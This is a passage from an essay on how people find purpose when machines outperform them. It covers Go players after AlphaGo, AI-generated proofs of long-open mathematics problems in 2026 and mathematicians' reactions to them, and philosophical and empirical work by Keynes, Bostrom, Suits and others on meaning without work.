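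This prediction fits the many people who happily play chess on a phone that could easily beat them. It fits Lee less well. AlphaGo received an honorary top rank, as if it were a player, but Lee compared facing it to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, which does not describe a close rival. By 2019 the gap was far too large for a contest. Lee complained that being number one no longer meant being the best. A machine can hurt a player in this way without counting as a rival, because it changes what an achievement is worth. The club player would be hurt too if she took pride in finding moves that nobody had seen before.

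Players who reached the top later may have less to lose. Shin Jin-seo became world number one around 2020, when everyone already knew that machines were stronger. Lee still compares human players with each other. In September 2026, he called the gap between himself and Shin the difference between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people improve faster the more they learn from AI (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

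### Why other fields may be harder

People play games largely for the sake of playing, so they still have a reason to play when a machine plays better. But a patient wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to care whether a person made it. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because a proof is useful whoever finds it, but many mathematicians want to find it themselves.

Chess and Go federations can also ban machines from competition, so human ability still decides who wins titles and prizes. But a hospital that banned a diagnostic program better than its doctors would harm its patients, and a company that refused to use a better design program would lose customers. Even in games, the ban protects tournament players far more than teachers, because students can study with the Go program KataGo for free.

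The record also probably makes the outcome look better than it was, because databases of professional games don't show what happened to players who quit in discouragement. Lee quit too, but his departure drew attention because he was famous. He also had other options, and he now teaches at a university.

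## What happened to mathematicians in 2026?

In 2023 the leading AI models struggled with arithmetic, and in 2025 they nearly matched the world's best high-school students in mathematics competitions. Between May and November 2026 they solved several problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Mathematicians had much less warning than chess players, who had watched programs improve for a generation before Deep Blue won. Some mathematicians had expected research to remain beyond machines.

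### The results up to October

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about points on a flat surface. Erdős believed that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports the result as settled and quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called the question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

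In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's Claude Fable model had found. The conjecture was that any map made of polynomials has an inverse also made of polynomials if it passes a certain simple test. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the counterexample was short enough for a tweet, so anyone with algebra software can check it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) notes that mathematicians soon moved on to asking what they could learn from it about the conjecture.

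A few days later mathematicians met in Philadelphia for their International Congress, the field's largest gathering, held every four years. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, announced at a press conference on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do now. On 24 July Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, probably the most famous living mathematician, spoke in a public lecture of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

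On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten more open problems. One concerned groups, the algebraic objects used to describe symmetry. In 1999 Mikhail Gromov had in effect asked whether finite objects can approximate every group in a certain sense, and Astra proved that they cannot. OpenAI published the arguments with certificates in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It put the computing cost at roughly $2,000, which Collas takes to mean per result. He points out that OpenAI did not say how many attempts failed. He also objects that OpenAI's explanation of the group result rests on an unrefereed preprint and on what experts regard as a strong hypothesis.

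The September result was the most contentious. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down in a finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the question for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The model took less than four days, according to HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on related fluid equations at about the same time. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude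 proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The status of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is less clear than that of the earlier results. In late November, Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

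Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration on AI (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). They complained of a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. They argued that mathematicians want people to gain understanding and insight as well as solutions, and that mass-produced proofs endanger the culture in which people do so. This misalignment is between companies and a profession, so it can exist even when a model does exactly what its maker intends. Tao signed the declaration, though he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

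On the night of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 machine-written papers. A column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick puts the number of open problems they solve, wholly or in part, at 372, while HotNews.ro puts it at 377. By the column's count, computers had formally verified about 300 of the proofs, and the remaining 70 or so depended on human readers. OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026).

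### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2026 Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, published a short story set in 2035. In it a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the influencer who typed the final prompt admits he understands none of the proof. Revue21 (2026), a French magazine, points out that something close to this happened within weeks.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann guessed that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on one straight line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians widely believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many theorems in number theory assume it or a generalised version of it. Claude had already failed once to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that Claude found a new partial result in the attempt.

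On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved both the original hypothesis and the generalised one for a related family of functions. Hindustan Times outlines the method. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier area of the subject. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

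He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure, some into December. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he said on 23 November it had been a joke. A figure of 60,000 pages also circulated, but IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* says that was another joke, about different work. Alpöge actually released about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he admits is "full of garbage".

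Nobody could read 17 million lines with care, but checking the proof doesn't require it, because Lean confirms that the argument establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the author has not added an extra assumption. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) checked both. He also ran proof checkers developed independently of Lean. One accepted the proof after about 28 minutes and another after about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A day after the release, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organisation behind Lean said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*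 (2026).

By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version the next day, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

A human proof announced on the same day is harder to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford released Masullo's unfinished draft of about 900 pages a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible. But according to the news agency IANS, other mathematicians soon raised problems that they had found with the help of AI models. The machine proof is many times longer than Masullo's, but it is more reliable because it is the only one in a form that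 computers can check.

Checking the proof is much easier than understanding it. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help him write an account of the ideas. Its second version is 265 pages long but still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" to get the proof from a machine. He pointed out that nobody fully understands the argument yet, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

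In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable mathematical outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Neither the Riemann proof nor the Navier–Stokes results could qualify before the second half of 2028.

### Why many mathematicians were distressed

The October release produced the most anguish. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried that night and woke his daughter. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." According to Daily Maverick, every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public was solved overnight. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, a well-known writer on mathematics, told Thompson that he felt "enormous grief" but also exhilaration on some days. More than a hundred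 mathematicians wrote about the release for the blog *Proofs and Prompts*.

These people are self-selected. A mathematician who was indifferent to the news had little reason to write to a blog, and journalists look for people with strong feelings. The testimonies are good evidence that some leading mathematicians were deeply upset, and of their reasons, but not of how common such feelings were.

One reason is that a discovery can be made only once. A Go player who loses to a program can still play a friend the next day, but a mathematician can't be the first to solve a problem that a program has already solved. Tao compared the experience to hearing a spoiler. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem in group theory, with colleagues who made about one breakthrough a year. He compared them to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur until a company dynamited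 the site and handed them the bones. Strogatz thinks mathematicians have lost the chance to be the hero who first solves a problem and explains it to the world.

New problems can only partly replace the old ones. Matt Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that his notebooks contain dozens of problems that public models cannot solve, and that he could easily think of harder ones. Such problems would keep a mathematician busy, but they are little comfort to Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel, who wrote that the questions behind 46 years of his work had gone. New problems also help only while people can think of them faster than machines can solve them.

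Some mathematicians grieve the loss of each other's company more than the loss of problems to solve. Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add theorems to his own, and said he felt Archimedes was writing to people like him. Josephine Yu, a colleague whom Baker quotes, feels part of a conversation that has gone on for thousands of years and fears that machines talking to machines will now dominate it. She accepts that a theorem is true whoever proves it, but says that AI-generated mathematics gives her less awe and joy. Her complaint differs from Lee Sedol's about no longer being the best, because her loss doesn't depend on how she ranks against others.

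Threats to careers are easier for outsiders to understand. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning after the release rewriting a research plan that had become obsolete. Tasmin Chu, another early-career mathematician, had to redo a grant proposal due the following week. Chu works on percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks. She told *Proofs and Prompts* that she was grieving the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not the answer.

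In August, *Mathematicians need to act* (Chu, 2026) had already explained why young researchers are especially exposed. Supervisors often give doctoral students fairly tractable problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case, and students learn the techniques of their field by solving them. AI handles these problems best. If machines solve them, the minimum standard for publication may rise beyond what a beginner can meet. Chu also expects talented people to leave because they no longer believe they contribute anything. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, another Fields medallist, has raised the same concern about publishing. He adds that a different standard, proving with AI's help something that AI cannot prove alone, might be much easier to meet.

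Mathematicians' jobs may suffer less than their morale. Baker observes that most universities employ so many mathematicians because many undergraduates take mathematics courses, and those courses will still need teachers. The mathematician Hannah Fry is less confident. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports her asking how anyone will justify funding a department if machines advance knowledge faster and more cheaply. A few months is too short a time to see much effect on hiring or enrolment, so predictions that departments will close are still untested.

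Much of the anger was about how companies behaved. OpenAI had approached François Charles, head of mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Paris, to form an unpaid advisory group of nine mathematicians. About a week after Charles told the press about it, OpenAI released the 722 papers and said it had benefited from the group's advice, but Revue21 reports that OpenAI had ignored that advice. The European Mathematical Society (2026) had already objected in September that outsiders could not use the model behind the Navier–Stokes result. Baker was angry that OpenAI might have acted unethically in scooping a rival team, though he took no side in that dispute. He was also sad that much of the press coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas had contributed to the result. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Anthropic's mathematician, Alpöge, had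 released a proof he did not fully understand, according to a news report reprinted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* on the blog Off the Kuff.

A company could have prevented some of this by warning people who work on a problem, crediting its predecessors, and releasing results a few at a time. That would have spared Humbert his frantic morning, but someone else would still have solved the problem. The Daily Maverick columnist, who sympathises with the mathematicians, thinks another company would soon have done the same thing and that a gentler delivery would not have changed the outcome.

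### More hopeful mathematicians

A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the July Congress, from incoming graduate students to Fields medallists, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. They most often described using AI to find techniques in branches of mathematics they did not know well. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him. He now asks a model which results he needs and says he reads them with more motivation. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct an example that would have been very hard to find even with a computer program, but the example was one part of his own larger project.

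Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal in July, expects people to supply new theories while AI handles technical details. He said that as AI gets stronger, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a detail, and the joy of studying mathematics will stay the same. Jordan Ellenberg similarly argued in a 2014 book that work a laptop can do stops counting as research, and that mathematicians move on to something else.

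This has worked so far because there was always something else, but Tsimerman doubts it will keep working. He points out that sceptics first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it might win competitions but would never do research. Several people at the Congress now say AI won't build new theories. They may be right, but their own use of AI in July is weak evidence either way.

The interviews also took place before the events of August to November. Tao grew more pessimistic over that period, and others may have too. Yet some optimism remained. Baker, writing after the Navier–Stokes announcement, was angry and in mourning but still called AI a fantastic tool that had helped him understand ideas he cares about. After the October release, Strogatz said a colleague had compared the new models to a telescope, because astronomers still choose where to point it. People outside the profession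 benefit too. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to prove Crouzeix's conjecture, which professionals had failed to settle for decades. Thompson reports that several mathematicians have examined the proof and think it works, though it still awaits formal peer review.

### Is understanding the real product?

Tao told the Congress that mathematicians do research for many reasons, and that until recently pursuing any one of them also served the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually came to understand the subject better and worked with others along the way. He warned that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result that machines could prove and verify but nobody could explain. Four months later, the Riemann proof came close to being such a result.

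The geometer William Thurston described a human version of this danger in 1994. Early in his career he quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but did much less to communicate his ideas. Other mathematicians left and the subfield died. Thurston had assumed that people wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted to understand the subject themselves.

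Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, builds his argument on Thurston's. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work and says that its product is human understanding, a shared ability to make sense of things that each person has to rebuild by reading, discussing and teaching. Mathematicians working on a problem produce a proof, and others who work through it gain the understanding that leads to new questions. Collas argues that machines are good at producing proofs but take no part in the rest of this cycle. Universities and funders have always paid for things they can count, such as papers and courses, and never directly for understanding. The danger is that they will stop paying mathematicians once machines can produce proofs easily, although understanding is as scarce as ever.

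He gives two reasons. First, somebody has to decide which definitions are worth making and which objects to name, and he says no system does this yet. Second, practitioners have told him that training models on published papers and online forums gave disappointing results, so AI companies commissioned new material from mathematicians. If this is right, the companies have found that careful explanation is worth paying for.

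Part of the argument is true by definition, because Collas defines understanding as human understanding. He concedes that machines may one day choose good definitions, but replies that somebody will still have to recognise them as good. A machine might learn to do that too. The rest of the argument is a value judgement that people's understanding of mathematics is worth paying for even when machines know more.

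David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee argues on practical grounds in his CNA commentary that people cannot apply a result unless they know why it is true. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets hospital scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. His claim is too strong as a general rule. Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version Alpöge and Claude proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and people can use them without understanding the proof. Understanding matters more in a case like compressed sensing, where someone had to see that the question was worth asking.

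Some mathematicians think people could understand more mathematics if machines knew all the answers. In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled, and would ask about the Riemann hypothesis and their own pet problems and work until they understood the answers.

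Chu imagines almost the same thing, an oracle that correctly answers any mathematical question, and expects people to understand less and talk to each other less, which she admits would be a defect of human psychology. As evidence, she writes that many universities now see students who get perfect marks for homework but do extremely badly in in-person exams. Students who want a grade are an imperfect guide to researchers who want to know something, though Tsimerman thinks many researchers enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might give it up.

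Litt's guides matter as much as his proofs. The Riemann proof came without a guide, and Manderscheid says human mathematicians can't understand most of OpenAI's 722 papers. Such a library could be closer to what Gowers fears, a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who share an understanding of parts of it. He compares this to areas of mathematics that survive only in decades-old papers nobody reads.

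### What mathematicians are doing about it

Some mathematicians refuse to take part. Mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics in late summer, and it attracted more than a thousand members within a few months. Some members display a red "No AI here" banner on their web pages. According to Revue21, the association said after the Riemann announcement that the proof drew on more than a century of human work but did not advance mathematical understanding by a day. Chu argues for a boycott because AI companies depend on mathematicians' knowledge, careful checking and explanations, so mathematicians can bargain by withholding them.

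Mathematicians' bargaining position weakened over the autumn. Independent mathematicians helped certify the Riemann proof, but the work took them only a day, and Anthropic employs its own mathematicians. Readable explanations still depend heavily on people outside the companies, such as Rubinstein. A boycott that deprived companies of those explanations would also deprive other mathematicians of them.

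Mathematicians have no obvious way to reserve problems for people, as chess federations do with tournaments, because anyone can work on a published question. But they can keep their own ideas secret. According to Conrad, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Chu has a proof strategy that a human rival would need three to six months to carry out. She thinks a frontier model with access to it could write up the result for perhaps $200. However, secrecy would damage the habit of sharing unfinished work, which she wants to protect.

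Others are trying to set standards. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of a conference in September 2025, lists values for mathematicians to preserve, threats to those values, and recommendations for individuals, mathematical organisations, policymakers and AI companies. Collas credits OpenAI with following parts of it in August, when the company published Lean certificates and did not claim human authorship, but he complains that the manuscript named nobody for readers to contact. Chu finds the declaration sensible but too weak.

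Baker, who serves on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journal editors should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. He agrees, but points out that universities have long used publications to measure candidates' ability. If journals don't separate human work from machine work, hiring and tenure committees will have to find another way to tell them apart.

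The most constructive response is what Tao calls digesting proofs: absorbing them, simplifying them and working out how they fit with the rest of mathematics. Manderscheid wants doctoral programmes to give credit for this as well as for solving problems, and suggests oral examinations and class presentations for undergraduates. AI can help with digesting proofs, as it did when Anthropic's team shortened the Riemann proof. But the backlog is large, since OpenAI released 722 papers in one night and Rubinstein is still writing an account of a single proof.

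Mathematicians disagree about whether digesting would be a good job. Manderscheid sees an opportunity to put understanding first. Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna, writing for *Proofs and Prompts*, imagined his colleagues reduced to priests who interpret a machine god for everyone else. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, one of the first to join the association, told Revue21 that the essence of mathematics is banging your head against a wall for months. She wants to understand how to reach an answer, not just be given one.

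## Can people live well when little depends on their effort?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that almost everyone would one day lose their usual work, much as mathematicians lost their problems in 2026. He expected living standards in rich countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, nearly ending the struggle for subsistence and, with it, what he called mankind's "traditional purpose". He thought this might be a blessing, but he dreaded the adjustment, because people would have to discard within decades habits formed over countless generations. He asked whether the result would be a general "nervous breakdown".

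Keynes thought he had already seen such breakdowns. He wrote that many wives of well-off men in England and America no longer had to cook and mend, and could find nothing they enjoyed more. He also thought most rich people with no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at leisure. Keynes relied on his own impressions, but the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won. They found that larger prizes brought a lasting rise in life satisfaction. But Swedish winners mostly keep working, so this result shows how money affects people who still have a role.

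Keynes suggested sharing out the remaining work in a 15-hour week. Incomes rose about as much as he expected, but hours fell much less. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that people work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's day. He said they took most of the gains as extra consumption, much of it an attempt to outdo the neighbours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames the well-off for taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s. Neither explanation suggests that people would stay in work alongside superhuman machines, because even people who always want more can't earn it if nobody will pay for their labour.

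### The argument in steps

The modern argument is that people need a sense of purpose to live well, and that they get much of it from being needed and from achieving difficult things. A person is needed when something would go worse without her effort, and an achievement means more when the result matters and there was no easier way to get it. If machines do everything better and more cheaply, nothing would go worse without her effort and there is always an easier way. Both sources of purpose therefore disappear, even in a rich and peaceful society.

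One objection is that people can be useful even to someone who is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Economists call this comparative advantage. It would protect people as long as machine time remained scarce. But if running another copy of the machine cost less than the secretary's food and rent, the lawyer would replace him with a copy.

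Another common reply is that hardly anyone is the best at anything, and most people find purpose anyway. Amodei uses this argument when he says meaning doesn't require being the best in the world. The blogger Scott Alexander adds, in his Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's book on the subject, that most people already make no unique contribution to the world.

This reply works well against the fear of losing first place, but people could also lose their usefulness. The ten-thousandth-best plumber in a country does not worry about the 9,999 better ones. She is useful because they are too busy or too far away to fix her customers' pipes. A machine that anyone can copy would always be available, so it could make her useless. Lee Sedol's complaint was about first place, and most amateur Go players never shared it. Losing usefulness could affect nearly everyone, and studies of game players provide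 little evidence about it.

### Bostrom's solved world

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) is about what people would live for if AI development went well. Bostrom separates two conditions that other writers often treat as one. In a post-work society, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study, raise children and decorate their homes. Bostrom calls this loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". In a "post-instrumental" society, people have no practical reason to make any effort, which he calls "deep redundancy". Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, gives Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that keep a body fit while its owner sleeps, and brain editing that supplies knowledge without study.

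Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem. His answer is a leisure culture, in which schools and communities would prepare people to enjoy conversation, art, sport, nature and spiritual life instead of preparing them for jobs.

Deep redundancy worries him more. On the podcast he compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and asked whether people without such constraints would become "contented pleasure blobs". He then described what a good life could still contain, starting with pleasure, which he thinks many people dismiss too easily and which might turn out to matter most. He added rich experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth, and then activities people pursue for their own sake, with goals they invent. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against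 it because she wants to play golf. Someone in utopia could likewise set herself a goal that counts only if she reaches it without a machine.

Invented goals may still feel fake, so Bostrom looks for natural ones that only people can fulfil. Suppose Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wishes that Anna herself would do something. She then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for her. Bostrom also gives the more ordinary example of traditions, which robots could not keep alive by performing the rituals on their own. Greenberg, the podcast's host, added that a couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had an AI write their wedding speech, however good it was. Bostrom also suspects that urgent needs now keep people from noticing many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors.

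Alexander finds parts of this gimmicky. A person could give a friend a reason to climb Everest by promising to be sad if the friend doesn't, but few people would take the arrangement seriously. He also doubts that sport would survive. A weightlifting contest would be dull if a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies, but he asks whether rescuers should come if a dying climber changes her mind.

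Hammerton raises a more basic objection. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people whose effort is redundant cannot do that. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend this view systematically against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. So although the book makes a good case that life after work could contain many valuable things, it doesn't establish that such a life would be better than a useful one.

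The Independent puts Bostrom's deep future anywhere from years to millennia away. Shallow redundancy may be the more pressing problem for people alive today, and evidence about people without jobs is somewhat relevant to it.

### Achievement and games

People could lose the sense of achievement in their work well before they lose their jobs. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful and that automation opens "achievement gaps", in which nobody deserves the praise when something goes well. For example, a doctor who used to work out difficult diagnoses might now approve a program's answers. Her patients do better and her salary is the same, but she can no longer take credit for the diagnosis. Danaher and Nyholm compare such gaps to the better-known worry that nobody is responsible when an automated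 system does harm.

Critics answer that when machines close off one kind of achievement, another may open, so workers need not lose overall. A doctor, for example, might gain time to persuade a frightened patient to accept treatment. This argument is good while machines outperform people at only some tasks, but weaker if they also become better at persuading patients.

Games offer a kind of achievement that does not depend on being useful. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* explains how Suits used the idea in his 1978 book. Suits makes a hero of the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and dies in winter. In his utopia, machines satisfy every need. Once people tire of travelling and lying on beaches, they turn to games, including some that used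 to be jobs. A man might build a house by hand for the challenge, even though a machine could provide one immediately.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what these games would be. Suits tells readers to start designing them now, so he must mean more than old jobs played for fun. Yet his utopia seems to exclude most existing games. Boxing injures people, Diplomacy requires lying, and even chess might become boring to people with endless time to study it. Danaher replies on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that advanced medicine could heal the boxers and that deception within the rules of Diplomacy harms nobody. He adds that people could move on whenever they exhausted a game. Chess players bored with memorised openings have begun to randomise the starting position, which partly supports Danaher.

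Danaher is less sure that people would settle for games. He suspects that they turn wants into needs and would soon chase status as urgently as they once sought food. Suits himself ends his story with the utopia collapsing. Its people decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, convince themselves that handmade houses are better, and ban the computers. Eventually they forget that carpentry was a game. Suits could be right that many people want their efforts to matter, but a fictional collapse doesn't prove it.

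### Do people have to need each other?

A friend told Greenberg that she still preferred talking to him about her problems to talking to an AI, but no longer felt this way about all her friends. He found this a little frightening. The speech published as *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* generalises from such cases. Its author thinks the greatest effects of AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", which will gradually reduce people's dependence on each other. He calls the account speculative and does not claim much rigour.

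The worry is easiest to see in friendship. When a man takes his troubles to a chatbot that listens better than his sister, he may benefit, but she loses the chance to help him. If everyone does this, each person gets more support and gives less, and the company's measure of user satisfaction records only the gain. Bostrom raises the possibility that dislike of such companions is a prejudice of people who grew up without them. That may be true of doubts about whether the chatbot is good for the man, but his sister still loses the chance to help him, however good a companion it is.

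The same reasoning applies to politics. Rulers have needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. Oil states offer a rough test because their governments can fund themselves from oil and rely less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. People could plausibly lose political power if rulers needed them less, but this evidence does not establish that they would.

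The sociologist Viviana Zelizer's *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) describes how American children lost their economic value between the 1870s and the 1930s as they left farms and factories for school. Children became an expense, yet their parents treated them as priceless. This gives some hope, because it shows that people can value someone who does nothing practical for them. But children still need their parents, so Zelizer's history doesn't show what would happen if neither side needed the other.

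### What happens to people without work

A textile factory employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal until it closed between 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. They collected diaries of how people spent their time, visited homes, recorded meals, and watched the main street.

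The villagers had unlimited free time but did less than before. Library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. When the researchers watched 100 people walk down the street, about two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six of the women, who still had homes to run. Men struggled to account for their days, and one wrote "in the meantime, midday comes around" to fill a gap in his diary.

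Poverty explains part of this. Families that the researchers called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult equivalent, while those they called apathetic had 19. The difference between men and women is better evidence that having something to do mattered, since husbands and wives were equally poor. But women's upbringing and duties already differed from men's before the closure, which could also explain the difference.

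Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and identity, and requires them to be active. Other institutions can supply each of these, but few supply all five to people who wouldn't seek them out. Her account doesn't imply that the work has to be useful, and a society without jobs could in principle provide all five.

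Larger studies confirm that unemployment lowers well-being. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 comparisons of unemployed and employed people, and found psychological problems in 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed. Unhealthy people are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed people over time also found that mental health worsened after job loss and improved with new work. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) used yearly surveys of German men to compare each man's life satisfaction in and out of work. Unemployment reduced it far more than the lost income could explain.

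This could mean that people need to be useful, or that they hate breaking a social rule. To tell these apart, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) studied long-term unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, and nobody needed their labour any more than before, yet they became markedly more satisfied with life. People who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied as before. Much of the pain of unemployment therefore seems to come from the stigma of not having a job when people are expected to work. If machines took everyone's job, that stigma might disappear.

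Andrew Clark (2003) found something similar in Britain, where unemployment hurt people less if many others in their region were also unemployed. But in Marienthal, where almost everyone was out of work, many people still became apathetic, perhaps because shared unemployment removes the shame without giving people a purpose.

Retirement is the closest thing to a socially approved way of not being needed at work. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) followed about 8,000 older Americans and asked them about their sense of purpose. People often retire because they are ill, so the researchers used the ages at which people qualify for pensions to isolate the effect of retirement. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mostly among poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. However, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among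 American men rose by about 2% at age 62, when they can first claim a public pension and many stop work.

These results are strong evidence that people don't need a job to have a purpose, but weaker evidence about how they would live if they weren't useful at all. A retired electrician can look back on a career, and may now mind her grandchildren or fix a neighbour's lights. Someone who never had a career would have none to look back on, and if machines also did the childcare and repairs, she couldn't be useful in those ways either. Tara Gruenewald and colleagues (2007) followed 1,189 Americans in their seventies for seven years, and found that those who rarely or never felt useful to others were more likely to die or become disabled. But failing health also makes people feel useless, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

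### Money and work in experiments

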